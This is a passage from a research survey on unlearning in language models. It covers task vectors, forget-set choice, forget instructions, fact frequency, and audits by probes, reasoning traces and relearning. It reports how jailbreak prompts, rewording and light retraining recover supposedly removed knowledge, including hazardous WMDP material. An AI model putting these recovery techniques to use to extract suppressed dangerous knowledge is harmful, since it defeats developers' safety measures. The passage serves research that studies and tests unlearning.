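Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, use bad examples the other way round. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic text, which makes it more toxic, and record how every weight changed. This list of changes is the *task vector*, $\tau$. They then subtract it from the original weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{toxic} - \theta_{original}, \qquad \theta_{new} = \theta_{original} - \lambda\tau$$

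If training on toxic text moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, that weight is 0.47 in the new model when $\lambda = 1$. Ilharco and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on separate data. The method is similar to using the reinforced model in the Harry Potter experiment, but Eldan and Russinovich subtracted changes in token scores rather than in weights.

The toxic text was online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large, based on 1,000 outputs from each version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

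| Version | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Subtracting the weight change produced by fine-tuning on toxic text cut toxic outputs to a sixth of their original level and only slightly worsened the prediction of ordinary text. A random weight change of the same size didn't reduce toxic outputs, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs, but it left the model producing gibberish. The average toxicity score was still 0.45, which suggests that the toxicity classifier doesn't work reliably on gibberish. Subtraction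 may do less damage because ordinary fine-tuning, unlike gradient ascent, has a natural stopping point, which limits the size of the weight change.

A vector from toxic training also contains changes unrelated to toxicity, such as those that help the model write short comments. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that, for this reason, subtracting the whole vector from Llama-2-7B could not remove toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers instead compared the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels. They removed what the vectors had in common and subtracted only the part specific to toxicity. This reduced toxic output and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

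### Harmful questions in a new form

Somebody has to choose the examples, however a developer uses them. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, object that researchers usually assume a ready-made forget set, which is often difficult to obtain. According to *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), Li and colleagues had to define a threat model, choose subfields, identify good databases and select the relevant texts to build the forget set for WMDP. A developer would have to repeat all this for each new kind of harm, without knowing in advance which sources to use.

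The collection can't contain every harmful question, so its value depends on how far the training carries over to questions outside it. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) reports, from more than 100 runs with various models, attacks and defences, that training against particular harmful answers also suppressed others it hadn't targeted. The paper calls this a ripple effect and attributes it to similarities among harmful answers, even those to questions about quite different crimes.

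A later paper, *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), reports less encouraging results. The researchers fine-tuned four small models for medical use while applying gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF project. The models' developers had already given them safety training. Afterwards, none of the models gave a harmful answer to plainly worded harmful questions. The researchers then put such questions inside 20 kinds of jailbreak prompt that were not used in the training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers each model gave to one set of these prompts.

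| Model | Original | Medical training only | With gradient ascent | Eraser | SKU | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 48.6 | 21.0 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 60.3 | 25.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14.2 | 39.2 | 22.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 28.6 |

Medical training weakened the safety of three of the models, so the fair baseline for gradient ascent is the models after that training. Gradient ascent roughly halved the rate of successful jailbreaks for the three smaller models and hardly changed it for the largest. Three of the four unlearned models were easier to jailbreak than the versions their developers released. The forty thousand examples were evidently enough to cover the subjects of the plain questions, but not the ways people disguise them.

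The other columns show methods meant to do better with the same amount of data. Eraser adds random text before and after the harmful questions during training, so that the model learns to ignore what surrounds them. It worked almost perfectly on one model and not at all on another. SKU, from *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024), subtracts a harmful direction from the weights, as task vectors do. It was the most consistent method, but models trained with it were much worse at summarizing medical questions than models trained with gradient ascent. DPO did well on the Llama models and poorly on the others.

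### Harmless questions that suffer

Training on a few harmful examples can also worsen a model's answers to harmless questions. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used only 50 harmful examples, on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, and continued training until the model gave no harmful answers to them. They tested Yao and colleagues' method and two others on this data, and RMU on hazardous biology. Then they looked for *knowledge holes*, harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned one answers badly.

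One of the two searches covered adjacent knowledge. A language model took keywords from each harmful example and wrote innocent questions around them. If an example explained how to mix dangerous substances, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. In the headline result, the replies to 75.2 per cent of these questions got the lowest quality grade, 1 out of 10, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

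For more distant subjects, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to find questions that would make the unlearned model fail. Of these questions, 98.7 per cent got the lowest grade. The search kept the questions that worked best, so this figure shows how many failures a search can collect rather than how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The 75.2 per cent is more worrying because nobody had selected those questions for their effect on the model.

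Standard tests had shown little damage. Ko and colleagues added the questions they had found to the retain set and trained again, but new failures appeared, and fixing the old ones made the harmful answers harder to suppress.

### How to choose the forget set

Most studies of harmful output compare training methods on one collection of examples. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) also varies the collection. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers the exact wording of songs and books, where success is easier to measure than with harmful behaviour. It contains 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books. Each unlearning request names 50 works that a model can recite, and software has to find text to train against.

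Collecting only the official text of each work misses copies and fragments that appear elsewhere. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python program, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. In one training corpus, matches of at least five words cover 94.2 per cent of the song, spread over at least 147 documents. About a fifth of the wording of a recent song by The Weeknd was already in a corpus that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Exact searches also miss translations, paraphrases and copies with different spacing. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which models completed passages word for word even after researchers had removed every exact match from the training data.

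To measure recitation, they divide each work into passages, give the model 100 characters $x$ and calculate the probability of the exact next 100 characters $z$:

$$p_\theta(z\mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$$

A passage counts as extractable if the model has at least a 0.001 probability of reproducing it in a single attempt. Good unlearning should make passages from the 50 works unextractable without affecting passages from other works.

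The researchers compared three main ways of building the forget set. Keyword search picks the documents in a corpus that share the most distinctive words with the work. Exact search finds the longest matching strings. As a limiting case, they also trained directly on the test passages, which a developer would not normally have. The table gives averages for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The third and fourth columns show the percentage drop in the number of extractable passages, and the last column shows the change in points on six general tests. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after adjusting their scores.

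| Forget set | Training method | Requested works | Other works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Exact search | SimNPO | 7.9 | 20.6 | −0.4 |
| Exact search | RMU | 34.8 | 44.3 | −17.6 |
| Exact search | UNDIAL | 84.5 | 79.0 | −2.0 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
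| Test passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |

No combination stopped the model from reciting most of the requested works without also stopping it from reciting most of the others. With SimNPO, the search results failed to suppress the requested works, while the test passages suppressed nearly everything. The same search results worked far better with UNDIAL, so a developer can't judge a collection separately from the training method. The comparison also can't separate the effect of better examples from that of more examples, because the forget sets differed in size and larger ones led to more training steps.

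Damage to a model's other abilities is more serious than losing the ability to recite other people's songs, which few users would mind. The damage varied greatly. Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks after training with SimNPO on the test passages, but 0.4 points with UNDIAL. Qwen3-8B lost 21.9 points on factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, although the unlearning was supposed to leave this knowledge intact.

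Harmful behaviour is harder to make a model unlearn than a song, whose definite text at least lets researchers construct test passages. A developer who wants to suppress dangerous advice has no complete text to search for and no full list of the questions that might elicit it.

### Listing what to keep instead

Sasaki and colleagues therefore propose to collect only what the model should retain. Their method, *exclusive unlearning*, has the model generate text of its own and trains it to become uncertain about whatever it wrote, while ordinary training preserves one field such as medicine. The loss is

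$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term is lowest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, so this training also has a natural stopping point. Software detects when the probabilities are nearly equal and returns a fixed refusal.

The four models gave harmful answers at most 0.3 per cent of the time on the jailbreak prompts that had defeated the other methods. GPT-5 graded their medical answers about as highly as those of models with medical training alone. The model is meant to lose everything outside its field, harmless or not, which a hospital or a mathematics tutor might accept. Sasaki and colleagues concede that the method is less suited to a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer would have to list everything that people might reasonably ask.

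## Why common knowledge is easy to feign ignorance of and hard to remove

Famous facts, like harmful advice, are hard to train out of a model partly because they appear throughout its training data. Writing in 2024, Ken Liu expected a car accident in Palo Alto to be easier to unlearn than the fact that Biden is the US president, and that to be easier to unlearn than the fact that the sun rises every day. The more fundamental a fact is, the more other facts depend on it, and a model that lost it would have to lose those too or contradict itself. Liu also expected an instruction to pretend ignorance to work best on common knowledge. If he is right about both, the topics a chatbot can most easily pretend not to know are also the hardest for its developer to remove.

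### What a model must know in order to hide it

A model can pretend not to know a topic only if it recognizes what belongs to that topic, which it does best for topics it knows well. A forget instruction should therefore work best on *well-captured knowledge*, which appears so often in the training data that the model recalls it reliably. Liu applies this to behaviour as well as facts, so a model that can imitate Donald Trump's way of speaking should also be able to avoid it. He points out that people are similar, since anyone who claims to have unlearned something must have learned it well enough to make the claim.

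Instructing a model to feign ignorance is riskier when the knowledge is obscure. Suppose an operator suspects that a private person's home address is somewhere in the training data. An instruction that states the address in order to forbid it puts the secret in the system prompt. The model may then repeat the address to a user, which it might never have done without the instruction. Liu calls this a variant of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

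The operator could name the person and leave out the address, but anyone who got hold of the prompt would still learn whom to look up. A general rule against giving out private addresses would avoid the problem, because it names nobody and the model only has to recognize an address when it is about to write one. The risk Liu describes is therefore greatest when no general rule covers the secret and the operator has to describe it. Under a general rule, the model also refuses openly instead of pretending to know nothing about one person.

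### Two explanations for the failure on invented authors

Thaker and colleagues tried instructing a model to forget TOFU's invented authors, but the instruction had no effect. This seems to fit Liu's argument, because the invented authors appear only in the benchmark's questions and answers, so the model had little text from which to learn what is associated with them.

However, the authors should have been easy to recognize, since nearly every question names one. The model had also memorized most of the answers, which is one way of knowing the material well.

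The fine-tuning itself may be the cause. It taught the model to answer a fixed set of questions with fixed answers, and the model may have learned to do so whatever text came before the question. Before it was fine-tuned on TOFU, Llama-2-7B had partly obeyed a similar instruction about Harry Potter. Afterwards, the instruction about the authors didn't change its responses at all, so the model seems to have ignored the instruction rather than followed it imperfectly.

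This explanation is also incomplete. Deng and colleagues worded the instruction differently, and it had some effect on a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the same authors. Instructions can also work for little-known real people, as they did for ordinary questions about Wikipedia figures such as Wilhelm Wattenbach. Rarity alone evidently doesn't make an instruction fail when the question gives the person's name.

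Telling the TOFU model to forget Harry Potter could separate the explanations. If it no longer obeyed, the fine-tuning would have damaged its ability to follow instructions. If it did obey, the authors or the wording would be the more likely cause.

A fuller experiment would vary how often each invented person appears in the training texts. The researchers would mix these texts with ordinary instructions and responses so that the model keeps following instructions. They would test only facts the model can recall when it isn't told to forget them, because otherwise real ignorance would count as successful pretence. Half of the questions would name the person, and half would refer to them indirectly, for example by job and home town. If Liu's argument is right, frequency should matter mainly for the indirect questions.

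### Instructions to forget famous people

Tests on well-known people avoid the artificial fine-tuning. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built the *RWKU* benchmark around 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, such as the novelist Stephen King. They checked that several models reproduce Wikipedia's text about these people more accurately than its text about less popular subjects. GPT-4 wrote the test questions, and the researchers kept only those Llama-3-8B could answer.

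They compared telling the model to act as if it had forgotten a person with several kinds of fine-tuning, one person at a time. The table gives averages over 100 people for the chat version of Llama-3-8B. Each figure is the percentage of the true answer's wording that reappeared in the response. The first three columns concern the person to be forgotten, so lower is better. The last concerns related facts that the model should keep, such as who plays Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining* when the target is Stephen King.

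| Method | Filling gaps in a text | Direct questions | Attacks | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Forget instruction | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| False descriptions with a preference loss | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

The instruction hid the most knowledge on all three tests. It did best even against the attacks, which included role-play, hints and questions in other languages. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and the attacks in the Wattenbach experiments easily defeated a forget instruction.

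The instruction also badly damaged recall of related facts. Perhaps a model that has a lot of information about a famous person can easily detect that a question relates to them, but is less able to identify where the forbidden topic ends. Gradient ascent hid less of the forbidden topic than the instruction did, but preserved more of the related facts.

The instruction had a weaker effect on Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. It lowered the model's score on direct questions only from 47.4 to 34.6, while gradient ascent lowered it to 14.3. Jin and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's limited ability to follow instructions. But Phi-3 also knew less about these people to begin with, which, by Liu's argument, would also weaken the pretence. Comparing two models can't settle which explanation is right. The benchmark's targets also include no obscure people, so its results support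 only half of Liu's claim, that an instruction can work well on famous people.

### Who has to know the topic to write a substitute?

Substitute completions seem to depend on familiarity in the same way, because writing them requires knowledge of the topic. GPT-4, which was very likely trained on the Harry Potter books, picked out the terms for Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary.

In RWKU, Jin and colleagues gave the model being unlearned only a person's name and a short description, then had it write its own training texts about that person. Gradient ascent on these texts worked much better on Phi-3 than gradient ascent on the person's Wikipedia article, reducing the score on direct questions to 14.3 rather than 37.9. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model's own texts are closer to what it remembers and contain less irrelevant material. A model can write such texts only about people it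 knows, so this method is better suited to removing common knowledge.

But the necessary knowledge can come from outside the model. In the AltPO experiments, a model that had never seen TOFU's fictional authors was given each question and its true answer in the prompt. It wrote false answers that were almost as useful for training as those from a model that knew the authors. Someone who asks a company to delete their data could supply the facts in the same way, however obscure they are. The company would have to handle the private data once more, but it could discard the training examples afterwards. With a forget instruction, any facts supplied this way would have to stay in the prompt.

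Substitutes can also fail when a model has detailed knowledge of a topic. Llama-3 had enough knowledge of the people in RWKU to write false descriptions of them, but training on these descriptions hid less of that knowledge than NPO did. The training also cut the model's score on general trivia questions from 53.5 to 25.8. Jin and colleagues think this happened because the training rewards the model for making things up.

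### Counting how often a model read a fact

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts that appear more often in a model's training data are harder to remove by further training. They began with invented facts so that they could control all the training data. They made up 10,000 people, gave each a random birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and wrote six-sentence biographies from templates. For a sixth of the people, they included ten times as many biographies, with the same facts in different words. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people. After training, the models could also answer about 80 per cent of the questions about the other half.

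They then trained the models against the answers to one kind of question, such as where a person worked. Some runs targeted the frequently repeated people and others the rarely mentioned ones. Afterwards they tested for the facts by asking the questions and by having the model complete a sentence from a biography, such as one cut off after "worked at".

In the smallest model, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the questions to below 20 per cent for both groups, but the model completed biographies about 20 points more accurately for the frequently repeated people than for the others. SimNPO produced a similar gap. The questions alone did not reveal this difference. Results on the questions and biographies diverged further in larger models, which suppressed answers better and kept more of the same facts in their biographies.

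Refusal training was the exception, because frequency made no difference. Biography completion stayed at 98 per cent or above for both groups, so the training removed almost nothing. Krishnan and colleagues think the models just memorized "I don't know", a phrase they had never seen in pretraining.

The second experiment used real facts and OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as "China" and "Beijing", appear within 200 tokens of each other in that data. They sorted the facts into three groups by count, trained the model to forget either the rare or the frequent group, and used the middle group as the retain set.

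| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Assorted facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |

With all three training methods, including refusal training, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones for the same loss of general usefulness. In some runs, it stopped correctly answering reworded questions about frequent facts. Krishnan and colleagues then showed the model each question with its answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". On this test, performance on the frequent facts never fell below 99 per cent. A model could therefore fail to name Beijing when asked for China's capital, yet still recognize it as the right answer.

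The counts are a rough measure of how well a model knows something. For example, the fact that Shakespeare wrote "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice" is classed as rare, with a count of 128, though the play is famous and most people just don't use its full title. Misclassified facts like this would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so the true effect of frequency may be larger than measured. The rare facts are also much more common than a private address that appears once or twice, so the results don't extend directly to such cases.

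The same lists of facts could help test Liu's argument about pretending. Krishnan and colleagues examined only training methods, but researchers could instead instruct OLMo-7B to forget the rare or the frequent capitals and compare the results.

### Repetition and connections

To explain why common facts should be hard to remove, Liu emphasizes the many other facts connected with them, while Krishnan and colleagues suggest that repetition strengthens the model's belief in them. The invented biographies partly separate these explanations. Because the people's details were random, the frequently repeated people had no more connections than the others, and repetition alone was enough to make their facts harder to remove. In real training data, frequent facts usually have more connections as well.

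Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied the connections. They drew a network for the Harry Potter books and another for US senators, linking names that occur together in the source texts. They then scored each test prompt $x$ by how close the names in it are to the most prominent ones:

$$\mathrm{DWIS}(x,R) = \sum_{n\in N_x} \mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n,R)}$$

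Here $N_x$ is the set of names in the prompt, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt contains name $n$, and $\mathrm{hops}(n,R)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest prominent name in $R$. A prompt that mentions Harry and a minor character two links away, once each, would score $1 + 0.85^2$, or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after training with the Who's Harry Potter method, which uses substitute completions, and became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent combined with a retain loss. Well-connected knowledge was thus more likely than other knowledge to survive substitute completions, but less likely to survive gradient ascent. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected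 facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages them repeatedly.

This seems to conflict with the biographies, where gradient ascent left more of the common facts intact. The forget sets may explain the difference. Krishnan and colleagues trained against one kind of question about unconnected people, whereas a forget set about one fictional world repeatedly mentions the same characters. Popularity might protect a fact when the forget set covers few of its appearances, but make it more vulnerable when the set covers many.

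The evidence for the reversal is also weaker than the correlations suggest. The score depends on how a question is worded, and a question with more names gives the model more clues. When Shah and colleagues rewrote low-scoring prompts to include more names, correct answers rose from 11 to 69 per cent after substitute training and fell from 13 to 4 per cent after gradient ascent. They take this as proof of a causal effect, but the rewriting changed only the question, not how the model had learned the fact. Another of their results conflicts with the reversal, because prompts that addressed the model as an official or expert had the highest average scores but produced more correct answers after gradient ascent. For Llama-2-7B and Harry Potter, the rate rose from 9.0 to 25.3 per cent.

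According to *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), models unlearned facts more selectively when the forget set matched whole passages of the training text than when those passages mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) reports that models recall examples that are easy to unlearn through differently structured internal circuits than hard ones, and uses the difference to estimate difficulty before unlearning begins.

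A fact that is hard to remove may still be easy to damage. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that, among facts models already answered correctly, fine-tuning on new information was more likely to corrupt the popular ones. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) likewise reports that, during further training, models repeatedly learned and forgot updated facts about well-known people and places but learned little about obscure ones. That contrast may partly reflect the scoring threshold, since an entity counted as learned only if it scored at least 60 per cent. In OLMo's best version, the average score rose by 9 points for the obscure entities and 7 for the well-known ones. Training a model to forget a famous fact may therefore damage other famous facts without fully removing the intended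 one.

### Why both claims can be true

Liu's claim is about instructing a model to feign ignorance, while the frequency experiments are about removing knowledge by training, but both effects can arise because common knowledge has many connections. A model with extensive knowledge of Beijing can connect it with the Forbidden City, the 2008 Olympics and the Chinese government. If an operator tells the model to feign ignorance of the city, each connection helps it recognize that a question is about Beijing. If a developer instead trains it not to name Beijing as China's capital, the knowledge may survive in any of those connections.

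The refusal results for the invented biographies fit this account. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a question without targeting the stored fact, and it left common and rare biographies equally intact. In that experiment, common and rare knowledge differed only when the model was trained against the answer itself. But OLMo-7B forgot rare facts more thoroughly than common ones even with refusal training, which the account doesn't explain.

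A model can easily avoid stating common knowledge, but the forecasting test showed that famous facts still influence its judgement even when it feigns ignorance convincingly.

The table marks what rests on experiment and what on argument.

| | Forget instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Hides direct answers well if the model follows instructions, but spoils answers about related facts (experiment) | Can stop the answers while much of the knowledge remains (experiment) |
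| Rare knowledge | Should miss indirect questions and may expose the secret (argument); results for questions that name the person are mixed (experiment) | Removes more than it does for common facts, at least for facts that appear 100 times or more (experiment); should also work for facts that appear once or twice (argument) |

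## What the model still knows afterwards

Researchers check whether a model still knows a fact by trying to recover it. They change the question, examine the model's internal activations or train the model again, because they can't tell from the weights alone whether the fact is still there. If every attempt fails, the fact is probably gone, though an untried method might still recover it. Eldan and Russinovich published their Harry Potter model for others to attack, and several researchers did, which makes it a good case to follow.

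### Asking in another way

Tests with reworded, translated or disguised questions measure how far the unlearning extends beyond the prompts its developers used. If a model passes, an ordinary user is unlikely to get the fact from it. The fact may still be in the model, though, because a model that detects the subject in any wording and avoids it would also pass.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked for questions on which the unlearning had changed the Harry Potter model least. They used a score that they had developed to tell whether a text was in a model's training data:

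$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $M$ is the 20 per cent of tokens in text $x$ to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A familiar text contains few surprising words, so its score is closer to zero. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 questions about Harry Potter, and for 103 of them the released model's score was within about 15 per cent of the original model's. Shi and colleagues then sampled 20 answers to each of those 103.

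Some of the model's answers were still correct, including that Hedwig is a white owl and that Hagrid's giant spider friend is called Aragog. It also gave the right effect for the spell "Alohomora", which unlocks doors, but attributed the spell to a "Magic for Good" series by another writer. The training had apparently removed the spell's connection to Harry Potter without erasing what it does.

On average, the answers contained 23 per cent of the words in the reference answers, compared with 10 per cent for questions the score had not picked out. Some correct answers are weak evidence that the model kept the knowledge, because anyone might guess that a dragon guards treasure, and 20 attempts could produce a correct answer by luck. The audit shows that particular facts survived but gives little idea of how many.

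*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) found that the released model scored 77 per cent lower than the original on the paper's own version of the familiarity score. The released model also scored lower in Spanish and Russian, although Llama-2 was so poor in those languages that the test had little to detect. Two jailbreak prompts modestly raised the released model's score, as did showing it the opening lines of the first novel.

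By contrast, the released model was almost as accurate as the original on trivia questions with two answers to choose from, and it did better on short-answer questions. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score overstates how well this method works, because a high score requires the books' own names and terms, which the training had replaced with generic words. The model had largely stopped writing as if it knew the novels, but it could still answer questions about them. It had also become less familiar with English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films, which the training was not meant to remove.

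### Questions that need the fact as a step

A model that has forgotten a man's French citizenship should also be unable to work out which continent his country of citizenship is on. *Multi-hop* questions like this test whether a model can still use a fact without being asked for it directly. If the model couldn't answer them, that would show that the unlearning had also reached the fact's consequences, which a refusal to state the fact can't show.

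*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark with six kinds of multi-hop question. The citizenship example is a chain question, the kind that earlier benchmarks mostly used. In elimination questions, the model must rule out alternatives. In backward questions, it starts from a false consequence and must work out what else is false. GPT-4o wrote the questions and was instructed not to state the connecting fact in them.

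The researchers measured what share of its original accuracy a model had lost:

$$\text{forget quality} = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

The table gives this share in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, so higher figures mean more forgetting.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
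| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector subtracted | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

After NPO, the model had lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on direct questions but only about a quarter on backward ones. A test limited to direct questions and chains would have missed most of what the model could still answer. No kind of question was hardest for every method, so a developer can't rely on testing just one kind.

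Qian and colleagues compared each model with the same model before unlearning, not with one retrained without the facts. Some of the remaining accuracy, especially on elimination questions, may therefore come from logic that would also work for a model without the fact. Oddly, one method, which shifts the model's attention away from key words, made Llama 55 per cent more accurate on questions that apply a general rule to a case. Unlearning can't add knowledge, so the training probably changed how the model handled that form of question. The six methods did not include refusal training or substitute completions, so it is unknown how those would perform on these questions.

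### Reading the internal layers

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts an answer from the numbers inside a model while the model processes a question. It tests whether the information is present before the output stage. A model may replace the information at that stage, as the models trained to say "forgot" did in their last layer. If the probe does no better than chance, the information is either absent from those numbers or in a form the probe can't detect.

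Lynch and colleagues trained probes on the trivia questions with two possible answers. For the easy questions, the probes identified the right answer as accurately in the released Harry Potter model as in the original. Combined with the trivia scores, this is good evidence that the released model still had much of the knowledge.

A negative result from a probe would have been harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024) report in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, yet jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. A probe reads only the activations that a particular question produces, and the weights can hold information that doesn't appear in those activations.

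### Reasoning that gives away the answer

Retained knowledge is easier to detect in reasoning models, because they write out intermediate steps before answering. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on WMDP. OpenAI's o3-mini checked the written reasoning, which still revealed sensitive information in 19.7 per cent of cases, even though RMU can effectively suppress final answers. *REDaCT* (2026) accordingly defines unlearning for reasoning models as removing the forget set's influence from both the reasoning and the answer.

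Measuring these leaks is difficult. *CiPO* (2026) gives the question, the forgotten answer and the written reasoning to a judge model, which scores from 0 to 1 how much the reasoning "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the answer. The score can't distinguish retained knowledge from a good guess, and a model that lists several possibilities may get a middling score whether or not it still has the answer.

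Preventing the model from writing its reasoning isn't a reliable remedy. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) cites a finding from R-TOFU, a version of the TOFU benchmark for reasoning models, that this can make forgotten answers easier to recover. In one of the paper's own runs, answer accuracy rose to its maximum when the model's reasoning was suppressed. Perhaps some training teaches a model to make mistakes while reasoning, which it then avoids by skipping the reasoning. The paper also warns more broadly that such interventions can distort the measurement itself.

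### Training the model again

*Relearning tests* measure how much of the knowledge the unlearned model regains after a little more training. The model passes if it regains no more than a model without the knowledge would learn from the same training.

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the released Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, about a tenth of the whole series. This brought its familiarity score close to the original model's starting level. But Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the sentences contained answers to some of the test prompts, so the model may have learned those answers again from the fine-tuning.

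Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, then made it unlearn that material using substitute labels of the kind Eldan and Russinovich used. They then trained it on passages that never mention "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after the extra training. The extra training recovered the missing name in more than 70 per cent of attempts when the unlearning had been brief, and less often when it had gone on longer.

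Training on text about the same subject can restore forgotten knowledge, even if the text contains none of the forgotten wording. Hu and colleagues made a model memorize an excerpt from the fifth Harry Potter novel, after which its continuations had an overlap of 0.84 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap to 0.19 and NPO reduced it to 0.03. They then trained the unlearned models on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, and the overlap rose to 0.78 for the gradient ascent model and 0.72 for the NPO model. Training on harmless background text also reversed the unlearning of hazardous knowledge on WMDP. With Zephyr-7B, this happened after all five unlearning methods they tried, and the answers regained most or all of their original quality.

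A small experiment with first names suggests why. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn them. When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", "Mark" came back as well. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the connection between them. Repetition also protected this connection. After 17 training steps, the model completed the pair every time if it had occurred seven times in the original data, but never if it had occurred only once.

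### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Related text can still give a model clues, so it's hard to know exactly how much of the recovery is memory. Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

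$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. In other words, the weights would look no different if the organization had been founded in 1949 and not 1948. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test.

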